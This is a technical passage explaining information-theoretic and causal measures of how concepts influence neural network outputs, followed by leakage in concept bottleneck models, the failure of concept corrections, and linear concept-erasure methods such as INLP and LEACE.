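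This changes if B is present more or less than half the time. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) calculates that when B is present with probability p, switching A changes the share of "yes" answers by |1 − 2p|. If A is still present half the time, its mutual information with the answer is 1 − h(p) bits, where h is the binary entropy function. For p = 0.1, the average effect is 0.8 and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

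This is the same 0.53 bits as for the coloured bars, because the two tables of concept against answer are identical. The answer is "yes" in 90% of cases when A is present and 10% when it is absent, just as it is "horizontal" for 90% of the red bars and 10% of the green bars. Yet changing A always changes the answer, while changing the colour never does. We therefore cannot distinguish the two cases using any statistic computed from such a table alone.

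### Redundancy and synergy

The copies are an example of redundancy, and XOR is an example of synergy. Partial information decomposition, which Jansma credits to Williams and Beer, splits the information that two variables jointly carry about a third into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{redundant} + \text{synergistic}$$

Redundant information is available from either variable, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from the two together. Researchers disagree on how to define redundant information, but a common and simple choice is the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). By this definition, two identical copies that determine the answer carry 1 bit of redundant information, and the two inputs of a balanced XOR carry 1 bit of synergistic information. For the bars, colour and shape carry 0.53 bits of redundant information,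 shape carries another 0.47 bits of unique information, and colour carries no unique information.

It would be easy to read the 0.53 redundant bits as meaning that the network can get its answer from either colour or shape. Jansma argues that a decomposition of causal influence has to start from interventions, and replaces mutual information with the largest difference in average output that anyone can produce by setting the variables:

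$$\max_{x,x'}\big(E[Y\mid do(X=x)] - E[Y\mid do(X=x')]\big)$$

With answers coded as 0 and 1, this measure is 1 for shape and 0 for colour, so all the influence is unique to shape. For the majority vote, it is 0 for any single copy and 1 for any pair. The three copies carry the same information, but controlling the answer takes two of them. Any of the three possible pairs can do this, so the redundancy in control is between pairs.

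Jansma also applied the method to a language model that scores how positive a text is, and tested it by adding words to 25 base sentences such as "this movie is". In "really bad", the negative effect came from "bad" alone. In "horribly bad", the negative effect was strongly redundant, since either word lowers the score. In "not bad", the two words had a strong positive synergy, although each lowered the score on its own. Someone who tested "not" alone would therefore misjudge its effect in this phrase.

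The method doesn't scale to long lists of concepts. The number of parts to estimate grows from 4 for two variables to 18 for three and 166 for four, and Jansma puts the practical limit at around five variables. The bottleneck models trained on bird images had 112 concepts.

### What conditioning repairs

Conditional mutual information gives the right answer for both misleading tables. Colour adds 0 bits of information about the output once we know the shape, and A adds 1 bit once we know B. The measure works here because, in each table, one concept varies often enough while the other stays fixed. A tenth of the bars have the unusual colour for their shape, and every combination of A and B occurs.

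To see what happens when concepts are near-duplicates, take a different network that answers by colour alone, so that recolouring a bar always flips its answer. Once we know the shape, colour can add only as much information as the shape leaves uncertain about the colour. If a share d of the bars have the unusual colour, this is h(d):

| Share of bars with the unusual colour | Information from colour, given shape | Does recolouring flip the answer? |
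|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 bits | Always |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | Always |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | Always |
| None | 0 bits | Always |

For the network that answers by shape, the conditional information is 0 bits in every row. At d = 0.1%, a researcher would have to distinguish 0.01 bits from 0 using one informative image in every thousand. If no bar has the unusual colour, the conditional information is the same for both networks, and collecting more images of the same kind won't help tell the networks apart. The researcher needs images in which colour and shape disagree, and may have to make them by editing.

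Janzing and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the two inputs of an XOR, A and B, are always equal. The output is then always "no", and a constant carries no information about anything, whatever we condition on. But if we change A and leave B alone, the output becomes "yes".

### Information flow

Ay and Polani define a version of mutual information in which interventions replace observations. Imagine that somebody sets X at random, using the frequencies p(x) with which its values normally occur, but regardless of what would normally have caused them. Information flow is the mutual information between the value they choose and the resulting Y:

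$$I(X\to Y) = \sum_x p(x)\sum_y p(y\mid do(x))\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid do(x))}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,p(y\mid do(x'))}$$

If setting X does not change the distribution of Y, the fraction is always 1 and its logarithm is 0. The flow is therefore 0 for colour in the bar images, for u₁ in the addition network and for a single copy in the majority vote.

It is also 0 for A in the balanced XOR, because half the answers are "yes" whichever value we choose. To find this influence, we have to set B as well, which Ay and Polani call imposing it:

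$$I(X\to Y\mid do(Z)) = \sum_z p(z)\sum_x p(x\mid do(z))\sum_y p(y\mid do(x,z))\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid do(x,z))}{\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid do(z))\,p(y\mid do(x',z))}$$

The flow from A to the answer is 1 bit when B is imposed. The formula also distinguishes the two systems that had the same joint distribution. With Y imposed, the flow from X to Z is 1 bit if Z copies X, and 0.31 bits if a coin toss decides Z whenever X and Y differ.

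Janzing and colleagues object that the answer depends on where a correlation came from. In the XOR example with identical inputs, if A and B both copy a shared cause, imposing B leaves A free to vary, and the flow from A is 1 bit. But if A gets its value from B, imposing B also fixes A. The weight p(x | do(z)) is then zero for every value of A except one, so there are no alternatives to compare and the formula gives 0 bits, even though the XOR is the same in both cases. The objection matters for concepts in images and texts because we rarely know whether one concept causes another or they share a cause.

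### Causal strength

The alternative that Janzing and colleagues propose treats each arrow in a causal graph as a wire. To measure the arrow from X to Y, they cut the wire and feed Y a random value instead, which they draw from the usual distribution of X independently of everything else. They then measure how far this changes the joint distribution. If Z stands for the other direct causes of Y, the causal strength is

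$$\mathfrak{C}_{X\to Y} = \sum_{x,y,z}P(x,y,z)\,\log_2\frac{P(y\mid x,z)}{\sum_{x'}P(y\mid x',z)\,P(x')}$$

Their example is a vaccine that older people request more often and that works less well for them. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection corresponds to giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or who wanted one. In a sample, one can imitate the cut by shuffling the values of X among the examples and recomputing Y. This is easy with a trained model if X is an input to the part that computes Y, as concept values are in a bottleneck model.

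Causal strength corrects the error that conditioning makes with near-duplicates. Janzing and colleagues prove that

$$\mathfrak{C}_{X\to Y} = I(X;Y\mid Z) + D\big[P(Y\mid Z)\,\|\,P_{\text{cut}}(Y\mid Z)\big]$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, which is never negative. So causal strength is at least as large as the conditional mutual information. The two are equal if X and Z are independent. For the network that answers by colour, conditional information supplies 0.08 bits when 1% of bars have the unusual colour, and the divergence supplies the other 0.92 bits. When no bar has the unusual colour, the divergence supplies the whole bit. For the network that answers by shape, the causal strength of colour is always 0.

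The measures compare as follows, in bits:

| | Colour of the bars (network answers by shape) | Unit u₁ in the addition network | One of three copies | A in a balanced XOR | A in an XOR with identical inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the output | 0.53 | 1.03 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information given the other inputs to the output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Information flow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
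| Information flow with the other inputs imposed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Causal strength | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Does changing it alone change the output? | Never | Never | Never | Always | Always |

Only causal strength matches the bottom row in every column. But when there are several causes, the strengths of single arrows don't add up to their joint strength. In the majority vote, each copy has a strength of 0, but cutting all three arrows gives 1 bit. Cutting two gives 0.42 bits, because two independent random values outvote the remaining copy only a quarter of the time. (Information flow from the same two copies is 1 bit, because Ay and Polani draw the values jointly, so the copies still agree.) In the XOR with identical inputs, the strength is 1 bit for each arrow and also for both together. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020)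 concludes that arrow strength can't measure how much each cause contributes to an outcome, and notes that its inventors never meant it to.

### Choosing the interventions

Information flow and causal strength both use the frequencies with which a concept normally occurs. Some distribution is necessary. *Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville et al., 2015) shows that how precisely a cause controls its effect isn't well defined without a probability distribution over the cause's states.

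The choice of distribution can make a large difference. Suppose the marker on 1% of a hospital's X-rays always makes a network answer "severe", and nothing else does. At the usual frequency, the flow from marker to answer is 0.08 bits. If we added or removed the marker by coin toss, it would be 1 bit. This is the channel capacity, the largest flow that any distribution of the marker can produce. Janzing and colleagues describe mutual information as measuring factual influence and channel capacity as measuring potential influence. They prefer the factual kind, partly because the effects of rare values are hard to estimate from sparse data. This is less of a problem for a trained model, since we can add the marker to as many X-rays as we like. The usual frequency is appropriate if we want to know how much the marker explains of this hospital's predictions, and the capacity is appropriate if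 we want to know whether a forged marker could change a diagnosis.

Simoes and colleagues make the choice explicit in a measure they call causal information gain. The user supplies a distribution p′ over the values to which they would set X, and the measure is the average reduction in the entropy of Y:

$$I_c = H(Y) - \sum_x p'(x)\,H(Y\mid do(X=x))$$

For the ice-cream shop this gives 0 bits for shorts and 0.41 bits for advertising, so the owner would now choose correctly. But the measure compares the entropy after an intervention with the entropy before it, and *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024), a follow-up paper, proves that the result can be negative. This happens in the XOR with identical inputs if each value is equally common. The answer is always "no" at first, so its entropy is 0, but after we set A the answer depends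 on B and has an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is −1 bit. The gain can also be zero when the concept does affect the output. If setting a concept to either value reduced the share of "yes" answers from 90% to 10%, the entropy would stay the same.

We also have to decide which combinations of concepts to allow, because changing one of two near-duplicates and leaving the other alone creates a kind of input that the data rarely or never contain. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, argue that we learn little from such changes. They give the example of a loan applicant, who would not appreciate being told that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan.

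O'Shaughnessy and colleagues train a generative model to produce realistic inputs from a few independent factors, and encourage some of those factors to carry as much information as possible about the classifier's output. Because the factors are independent and nothing else in the model causes them, the information flow from these factors to the output equals the mutual information between them, so measuring it requires no separate interventions. They add that this equality depends on their modelling assumptions, and that mutual information is not a causal measure in general.

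If we allow only natural combinations of colour and shape, we have no inputs that distinguish a network that answers by colour from one that answers by shape. The two networks give the same answers as long as colour and shape always agree, so the difference hardly matters until somebody uses the network on images from another source, where a red bar may be vertical.

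## Why can correcting a concept in a bottleneck model fail to help?

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer from its concept values, so correcting a wrong value should improve the answer. It usually did in the knee model of Koh and colleagues. Replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with the radiologists' values reduced the error in the arthritis grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 (root mean square error, on a scale from 0 to 3). But in one version of the model, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found a similar result on SkinCon, a dataset of skin disease images. Corrections raised the average error under three of their four training methods, whichever rule they used to choose which concepts to correct.

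The concept values influenced the answers in these models, since overwriting the values changed the answers. But a classifier can learn to work with the model's own concept values, which may differ from the true ones in ways other than being mistaken. If a value also carries information about something else (leakage), correcting it erases that information along with any mistake.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

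How much a learned concept leaks depends partly on how training connects the two halves of the model: g, which predicts the concepts, and f, which predicts the answer from them. Koh and colleagues compare three methods:

- Independent training fits g to the true concepts, and separately fits f to the correct answers with the true concepts as its input. The two halves meet only when the model is in use.
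- Sequential training fits g first, then trains f on the concept values that g predicts.
- Joint training fits both at once, by minimising a weighted sum of the error in the answer and the error in the concepts:

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),y\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(g(x),c\big)$$

Independent training fits f to the true concepts, so f can't learn to use extra information in g's predictions. In sequential training, f learns from those predictions, which vary in ways that the true concepts don't, even though g isn't rewarded for encoding the answer. For example, g might give "black wings" a probability of 0.95 for most crows and 0.8 for most blackbirds, and f could learn to tell the species apart by that difference. In joint training, errors in the answer also change g. If λ is small, g can lower the total loss by shifting its concept values to encode information about the answer.

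The hints make the model more accurate as long as nobody corrects it. On the bird photographs, the joint model of Koh and colleagues had a species error rate of 19.9%, compared with 24.0% for the independent model and 24.3% for the sequential one, but corrections worked best on the independent model. On the knee X-rays, the independent model had a slightly larger error than the other two before any correction and a smaller one after all ten concepts were corrected. Koh and colleagues expected this because the independent model's classifier was trained on true concept values and the other two on predicted ones. The knee model that got worse with correction was a joint model with λ = 0.01, whereas their main joint model used λ = 1.

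### Hard values, soft values and embeddings

Leakage also requires room for extra information in the concept representation. A hard concept value is 0 or 1, a soft value is a probability, and a logit is the logarithm of the odds, which can be any real number. An embedding represents each concept with a vector.

Even a probability has plenty of room. Suppose a model has two concepts, each present half the time and independent of the other, and the correct answer is "yes" if at least one of them is present. Joint training might produce these values in the slot for the first concept:

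| First concept | Second concept | Value in the first slot | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 0.1 | No |
| Absent | Present | 0.4 | Yes |
| Present | Absent or present | 0.9 | Yes |

If we count values above 0.5 as "present", this slot is always right about the first concept. But its value also encodes the answer, and f may just check whether it is above 0.25. For an image that contains only the second concept, the model correctly answers "yes". If someone replaces the 0.4 with the true value, 0, the answer changes to "no". Confirming that the second concept is present doesn't help, because f ignores the second concept's slot.

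Parisini and colleagues trained models on this kind of task and plotted the values for the first concept. In a hard model with independent training, the values before rounding were mostly close to 0 or 1. In a soft joint model with λ = 1, the values also varied with the second concept and the answer. With λ = 0.01, their distribution looked more like the answer's than the concept's.

Rounding removes the difference between 0.1 and 0.4, but it also removes useful information about the model's uncertainty. Shin and colleagues found that hard values initially gave more errors than soft ones, although the gap closed quickly if they corrected the most uncertain concepts first. Parisini and colleagues treat hard models with independent training as free of leakage by construction, which is nearly right. A detector's mistakes might still correlate with the species. For example, it might report black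 wings on any bird that looks like a crow, so that even a 0 or 1 contains more information about the species than the true concept would. But a classifier trained on the true values would not have learned to use that extra information.

Logits give a model more room than probabilities to encode information beyond the concept itself. Logits of 4 and 8 correspond to probabilities of 98% and 99.97%. Both mean the concept is almost certainly present, but the second logit is twice as large an input to f. Logits also make corrections harder to set, because a concept known with certainty to be present would have an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues instead used the 5th percentile of each logit in the training data for "absent" and the 95th for "present". When they trained a joint model whose classifier received probabilities, the error on the birds rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but corrections worked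 better.

Concept embedding models have the most room. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. The classifier receives the mixture

$$v = p\,v^{+} + (1-p)\,v^{-}$$

Training compares only p with the true concept. The vectors can hold anything else about the image that helps predict the species, as long as one can still predict the concept from them. To correct a concept, we set p to 0 or 1, which selects one of the two vectors. Both come from the same image, so whatever the selected vector contains about the species stays in the bottleneck after the correction.

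### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure two kinds of leakage. The concepts-task leakage score of concept i is the excess information that the learned concept ĉᵢ carries about the correct answer y, compared with the true concept cᵢ:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{1}{H(y)}\,\max\big\{I(\hat c_i;y) - I(c_i;y),\ 0\big\}$$

The interconcept leakage score does the same for pairs of concepts. Let s(a, b) be the mutual information between a and b, divided by the geometric mean of their entropies. The score is the amount by which s is larger for the learned pair than for the true pair:

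$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big\{s(\hat c_i,\hat c_j) - s(c_i,c_j),\ 0\big\}$$

Both leakage scores lie between 0 and 1, and averaging them over concepts gives the scores for a whole model. A negative difference counts as 0, because it means the model has learned the concept badly. The subtraction matters because true concepts should carry information about the answer, and often about one another.

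In the example with two concepts, the answer has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The true first concept provides 0.31 bits of information about the answer, or 38% of the total, while the value in the first slot provides all 0.81 bits. The concepts-task score is therefore 0.62. If the second slot holds only 0s and 1s, the interconcept score is 0.41. This is because the true concepts are independent, but when the first concept is absent, the value in the first slot (0.1 or 0.4) can be used to tell whether the second is present.

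Neither formula contains f or the model's output. Suppose we keep the same slots but use a classifier that outputs "yes" when either value is above 0.5. It is also always right, and the leakage scores don't change. But it ignores the difference between 0.1 and 0.4, so corrections don't harm it. The scores measure the information available to f, and finding out whether f uses that information requires an intervention.

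### Leakage and the effect of correction

For that intervention, Parisini and colleagues replace every predicted concept with its true value and record the accuracy. They subtract it from the accuracy of a reference classifier, which has the same architecture but has trained on the true concepts:

$$S_{\text{int}} = \text{accuracy of the reference} - \text{accuracy of } f \text{ on the true concepts}$$

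A score of 0 means that f predicts as well from the true concepts as a classifier of its kind can. In the two-concept example, the classifier that checks only the first slot scores 0.25, because it is wrong whenever only the second concept is present. The other classifier scores 0. The score compares f with a reference, so a model doesn't score badly just because its concepts are insufficient or its classifier is too simple.

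They then compared pairs of models that looked equally good by the usual standards. They used the three synthetic datasets from their completeness test: TabularToy, where the majority of three concepts decides the answer, and dSprites and 3dshapes, which consist of simple computer-generated images. The reference accuracy was 1.000 on all three, so the accuracy with true concepts follows from the intervention score:

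| Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Accuracy with true concepts | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, soft, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy, logit, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.699 | 0.301 |
| dSprites, logit, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| dSprites, logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.861 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes, soft, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
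| 3dshapes, soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.326 | 0.674 |

The second TabularToy model is slightly more accurate than the first on both concepts and answers, but it is wrong about 30% of the time when given the true concepts. In each pair, the model that did worse had higher leakage scores.

The two TabularToy models are hard to compare because one uses probabilities and the other logits. Suppose a classifier without leakage had learned to answer 1 when its three logits add up to more than zero. If it received 0s and 1s as corrections, it would wrongly answer 1 when only one concept was present, as in about 31% of the dataset. A poor choice of logits can therefore do as much damage as the leakage seems to have done. The 3dshapes pair avoids this problem because both models use probabilities. Both also predict the concepts perfectly after rounding, but the one with weaker concept supervision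 gets about two thirds of the images wrong when it receives the true values.

To find out how general the pattern is, Parisini and colleagues trained soft and logit models with many values of λ. Models whose learned concepts carried more excess information about the answer tended to lose more accuracy when they received the true concepts. The correlation between a model's concepts-task score and its intervention score ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 on six synthetic datasets, and was 0.72 on the bird photographs and 0.49 on a set of skin lesions. Interconcept leakage mostly had a lower correlation with the intervention score, between 0.41 and 0.86. On each kind of synthetic data, the correlation between the concepts-task and intervention scores was weaker in the version whose true concepts were more closely related.

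These correlations don't show that leakage caused the losses. The models differ in λ and in the form of their concept values, and both affect the leakage as well as how far the predicted values are from 0 and 1. A cleaner test would remove the extra information from one model's concepts and change nothing else. Still, the two-concept example shows how leakage can produce such a loss, and the results are what one would expect if classifiers usually use the leaked information.

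### Gain, response and harm

The effect of correction is often taken as a measure of how much a model relies on its concepts, but there are three effects one might measure:

- The gain is the improvement in accuracy when true values replace the predicted ones.
- The response is how far the output moves when somebody overwrites a concept with any value.
- The harm is the loss of accuracy when wrong values replace the predicted ones.

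The model's response to a changed concept is closest to what causal influence means. The gain from correcting concepts also depends on how many mistakes there were to correct. The first 3dshapes model in the table gained nothing from the true concepts because it already predicted every concept correctly. Its answers still depended entirely on the concept values, which were its classifier's only input.

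A small gain from correcting concepts is weak evidence that they have little influence on the classifier. Koh and colleagues' bird models already predicted about 97% of concept values correctly, so a random correction usually replaces a value that was already right. Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 randomly chosen concepts to halve the error on the bird photographs, but only 12 when they started with those whose predictions were most uncertain. The concepts had the same influence on the classifier in both tests.

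A negative gain shows that the concepts influence the output, but in a way that doesn't fit their true values. Leakage can cause this, but so can giving every bird of a species the same concept labels, as Shin and colleagues describe. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but some have white ones. If a model correctly predicts white underparts for one of these birds, it may name the wrong species, and the answer improves only when the value is changed to black. If the model had predicted black, correcting it to white would make the species prediction worse.

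Some results remain unexplained. When Koh and colleagues replaced the knee model's small neural classifier with a linear one, corrections helped less, although accuracy before correction was similar. This happened even under independent training, where the classifier learns only from true concepts.

Intervening on a concept can greatly increase errors if it replaces a correct prediction with a wrong value. Researchers often set a concept to 0 if the relevant part of the bird is hidden, but a black tern with hidden wings still has black wings. Shin and colleagues applied this rule to photographs in which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so any change to a concept introduced a mistake. The error rate rose to more than seven times its original level.

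Measuring gain and harm together is more informative than measuring either alone. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2025, revised 2026) measure both for three kinds of model on photographs of birds, animals and faces: a standard bottleneck, a concept embedding model, and a standard bottleneck with an extra training term that encourages the image filters inside the network to form separate groups. They also score each model's "concept integrity", which is high if each group of filters responds mainly to one concept and the filters for each concept are mostly in one group.

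On all three datasets, the model with the extra term gained nearly as much accuracy as the standard bottleneck when given true concepts, and lost more than the embedding model when given wrong ones. On the bird dataset, it also gained more than the embedding model from true concepts. The two models had almost the same accuracy before correction (68.7% and 68.8%), so the difference isn't explained by one having more room to improve. Huang and colleagues suggest that in the model with higher integrity, less information reaches the classifier without passing through the concept values.

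Huang and colleagues consider a rival explanation, that this model's bottleneck has more capacity. They reply that if bypassing were unchanged, wrong concepts would not have caused a larger drop. But a classifier that puts more weight on its concept values, for any reason, would gain more from true values and lose more from false ones. The integrity scores don't match the gains very well either. On the faces, the standard bottleneck had the lowest integrity of the three models but gained at least as much as the model with the highest. The two more responsive models both represent each concept as a single number, whereas the embedding model uses a vector. Each model was trained only once, so the curves are suggestive at best, and Huang and colleagues warn against treating them as a causal measurement of leakage.

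### The case for leakage

Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that preventing leakage so that it can't spoil corrections would make most concept-based models useless. The lists of concepts that people can afford to annotate are usually incomplete, so the image contains information about the answer that the true concepts lack. A model that can't pass this information to its classifier will be less accurate.

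Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsy images, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. Joint training may cause the model to encode what the image reveals about spread in its value for tumour grade. The recommendations then improve, but a doctor who corrects the grade also unknowingly overwrites the information about spread.

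Their experiments suggest that this is common. Leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed some of the concepts. It also increased in 7 of 9 comparisons when they used a linear classifier for a task that needed a non-linear one, since part of the non-linear computation then has to happen in the learned concepts. Stronger concept supervision reduced leakage but did not eliminate it, and when the supervision was too strong, some models no longer learned the task properly.

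Espinosa Zarlenga's answer is to let the information through but keep it away from the values that people correct. Suppose we can divide each learned concept Ĉᵢ into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction overwrites and a residual Rᵢ that it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold. The first is sufficiency:

$$I(Y;R\mid C) \approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

so that the residuals contain everything in the image that bears on the answer and is missing from the true concepts. The second is localisation:

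$$I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

where the subscript −i stands for all the other concepts. It requires that the part we overwrite add as much information about the answer to the rest of the bottleneck as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

The two-concept example violates localisation. The true first concept adds half a bit about the answer once we know the second, but the value in the first slot adds all 0.81 bits if the second slot holds nothing useful. Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee that corrections will work, because the conditions concern only what the bottleneck contains. Espinosa Zarlenga points to hybrid models, which add unlabelled slots next to the concept slots. Such models can satisfy both conditions, but the classifier may still rely on the unlabelled slots instead of the concepts.

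The proposed remedy is an extra term in the training loss, which penalises the model for wrong answers when all its concepts have been corrected:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\big]$$

Here g(x | C := c) is the bottleneck for input x after someone has set every concept to its true value. If the corrected bottleneck consists of exactly the true concepts and the residuals, then the best possible classifier brings this loss down to

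$$H(Y\mid C,R) = H(Y\mid C) - I(Y;R\mid C)$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so the only way to reduce the loss further is to increase the information in the residuals, as sufficiency requires.

This proof assumes localisation instead of establishing it. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that localisation should follow because training tends to find simple solutions. Corrections already deliver the concept to certain places in the bottleneck, so encoding it again somewhere else would be a more complicated solution. This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it comes from experiments.

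Most of these use the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. Without the extra term, several leaky models, including a hybrid with 500 extra slots, hardly improved with correction. With the term, they improved substantially. The hybrid model compares with an independent bottleneck, which leaks very little, as follows:

| | Independent bottleneck | Hybrid with the extra term |
|---|---|---|
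| Task accuracy before correction | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept score (AUROC) | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Shared with an independent bottleneck among the five largest weights for each species | 4.45 | 4.31 |

The last row compares which inputs have the largest weights in the linear classifiers. Two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starts share an average of 4.45 of their top five inputs. The hybrid shares almost as many with an independent bottleneck, even though it has 522 inputs. Without the extra term, the hybrid shares only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky model uses its concepts much as the independent one does, and that if we call one interpretable, we should call the other interpretable too.

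The weights support a weaker conclusion, that the concept slots matter to the hybrid's classifier. Comparing the five largest weights ignores the contribution of the small ones, and 500 small weights can add up to a large contribution. After several corrections, the hybrid was also more accurate than the independent bottleneck was with all 22 true concepts, so it must be getting a good deal of its accuracy from the unnamed slots.

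Missing concepts may not be the main reason for the independent model's low accuracy. Parisini and colleagues trained a classifier on the true concept values in a version of the bird dataset that also kept 22 concepts, and it reached 83.6% accuracy. This suggests that much of the shortfall comes from errors in predicting the listed concepts, and that the extra slots partly make up for these errors as well as for the missing concepts.

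Some other results are consistent with the worries about leakage. On an animal dataset with only 9 of its 85 concepts, soft joint models trained with the extra term started out more accurate than independent ones, but their accuracy fell as concepts were corrected. These models have no separate residual, so they store leaked information in the concept values that corrections overwrite. Hybrid and embedding models store it elsewhere, and corrections helped them. So whether leakage makes corrections fail depends on both how much information leaks and where the model stores it.

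### Does a good response make a model interpretable?

Researchers disagree most sharply over concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2022. Parisini and colleagues argue that these models favour accuracy over interpretability and may be unsuitable for high-risk uses. In their experiments, the models' accuracy correlated with how much the concept vectors revealed about the answer, but not with concept accuracy. They also cite the 2022 paper's finding that removing up to 90% of the concepts from training left accuracy on the bird dataset essentially unchanged. Stronger concept supervision, which reduces interconcept leakage in ordinary bottleneck models, increased it in the concept vectors.

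Espinosa Zarlenga does not deny that the vectors leak, but argues that embedding models respond to correction about as well as independent bottlenecks, or better, even when the list of concepts is incomplete. Because there is no agreed measure of interpretability, Espinosa Zarlenga judges models by measurable proxies such as this response, and finds that leaky models do well on them. A leaky model's concepts may only partly explain its answers, but on this view a model without leakage does no better when concepts are missing.

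That last claim confuses the correct answer with the model's answer. An incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain why a bird is a cardinal. But a hard bottleneck computes its answer from the listed values alone, so those values and the classifier fully explain why the model answered "cardinal", even if the answer is wrong. In a leaky model, they don't fully explain the model's answer. Some users will reasonably accept that loss in exchange for 26 points of accuracy.

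Parisini and colleagues also dispute that a good response to correction is evidence of interpretability in embedding models. The original training procedure corrects each concept with a probability of 0.25, so the model learns to predict from corrected concepts. These corrections use the true value, so they always select the vector that matches the image, v⁺ if the concept is present and v⁻ if it is absent. The model can therefore do well by putting more information about the answer into the matching vector than into the other one. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage, and they found it in models trained on TabularToy and on the birds, but not on dSprites, 3dshapes or the skin lesions. It was stronger when training included more frequent corrections.

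In a model like this, setting "crest" to its true value could improve the answer because the selected vector contains evidence for "cardinal", regardless of what the classifier has learned about crests. The intervention score can then be 0 despite severe leakage. Wrong corrections don't reveal the problem either, because they select the less informative vector and accuracy falls, just as it would if the classifier used the concept properly.

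It would help to examine the model's wrong answers. Suppose someone sets the crest concept to "absent" for a cardinal. If the model uses crests as a birdwatcher would, its answers should shift towards red birds without crests, such as the summer tanager. If the other vector merely contains less information about the species, the answers should scatter. Accuracy falls in both cases, so accuracy curves alone can't distinguish them.

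## What happens when a concept is erased from a representation?

Most neural networks have no single component where researchers could overwrite a concept's value. They can instead edit the activations until linear probes can no longer predict the concept from them, then check whether the network does worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed this test in *Amnesic Probing* and tried it on BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, erasing that information should make its predictions worse.

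For parts of speech, amnesic probing works as follows:

1. Run sentences through BERT, record the activations for each word at one layer, and train a linear probe to read the word's part of speech. If the probe does no better than always guessing the commonest tag, there is nothing to erase.
2. Project the activations so that linear probes can no longer read the part of speech.
3. Feed the edited activations to the rest of the network and measure how often it still predicts the right word.
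4. Repeat step 3 after removing equally many random directions instead. Any edit can do harm, so only damage beyond this counts as evidence that the network used the concept.
5. Attach each word's true part of speech to its edited activations, retrain the layers that follow, and measure the accuracy again. If it doesn't recover, the edit also removed something else.

The result depends heavily on step 2. It understates the network's reliance on the concept if the edit leaves part of the concept behind, and overstates that reliance if the edit destroys other information.

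### Three ways to project out a concept

The basic operation removes one direction from the activations. If a probe has weights w, scaled to length 1, the edited activations are

$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w$$

The product wᵀh′ is 0 for every input, so this probe now gives the same reading for nouns and verbs.

After one probe's direction is projected out, a new probe may still find the concept along another. Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (2, 1) when a concept is present and (0, 0) when it is absent. If a probe relies on the first activation alone, projecting out its direction leaves the second, which still averages 1 in one group and 0 in the other. *Null It Out* (2020) therefore repeats the projection in a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Each round trains a new classifier on what remains and projects out its directions. Elazar and colleagues stopped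 when the classifier's accuracy came within one point of what always guessing the most common value would achieve. INLP guarantees only that the classifiers from its own rounds can no longer predict the concept. The last classifier's failure makes it a reasonable guess that other linear classifiers can't predict it either, but doesn't prove it.

Mean projection removes the direction that leads from one group's average to the other's. In the example this direction is (2, 1), and removing it leaves the combination h₁ − 2h₂, which averages 0 in both groups. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that one such projection hid gender in word embeddings from linear classifiers, while INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds. Adding random projections after the mean projection had the same overall effect on the embeddings as INLP, so many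 of INLP's later rounds seem to do little more than random damage.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy, if and only if the activations have the same average for every value of the concept. Jensen's inequality shows that equal averages are sufficient. It implies that a linear predictor's average loss on the examples with a given concept value is at least its loss at their average activation. If that average is the same for every value, always guessing the predictor's output at that average does at least as well as the predictor.

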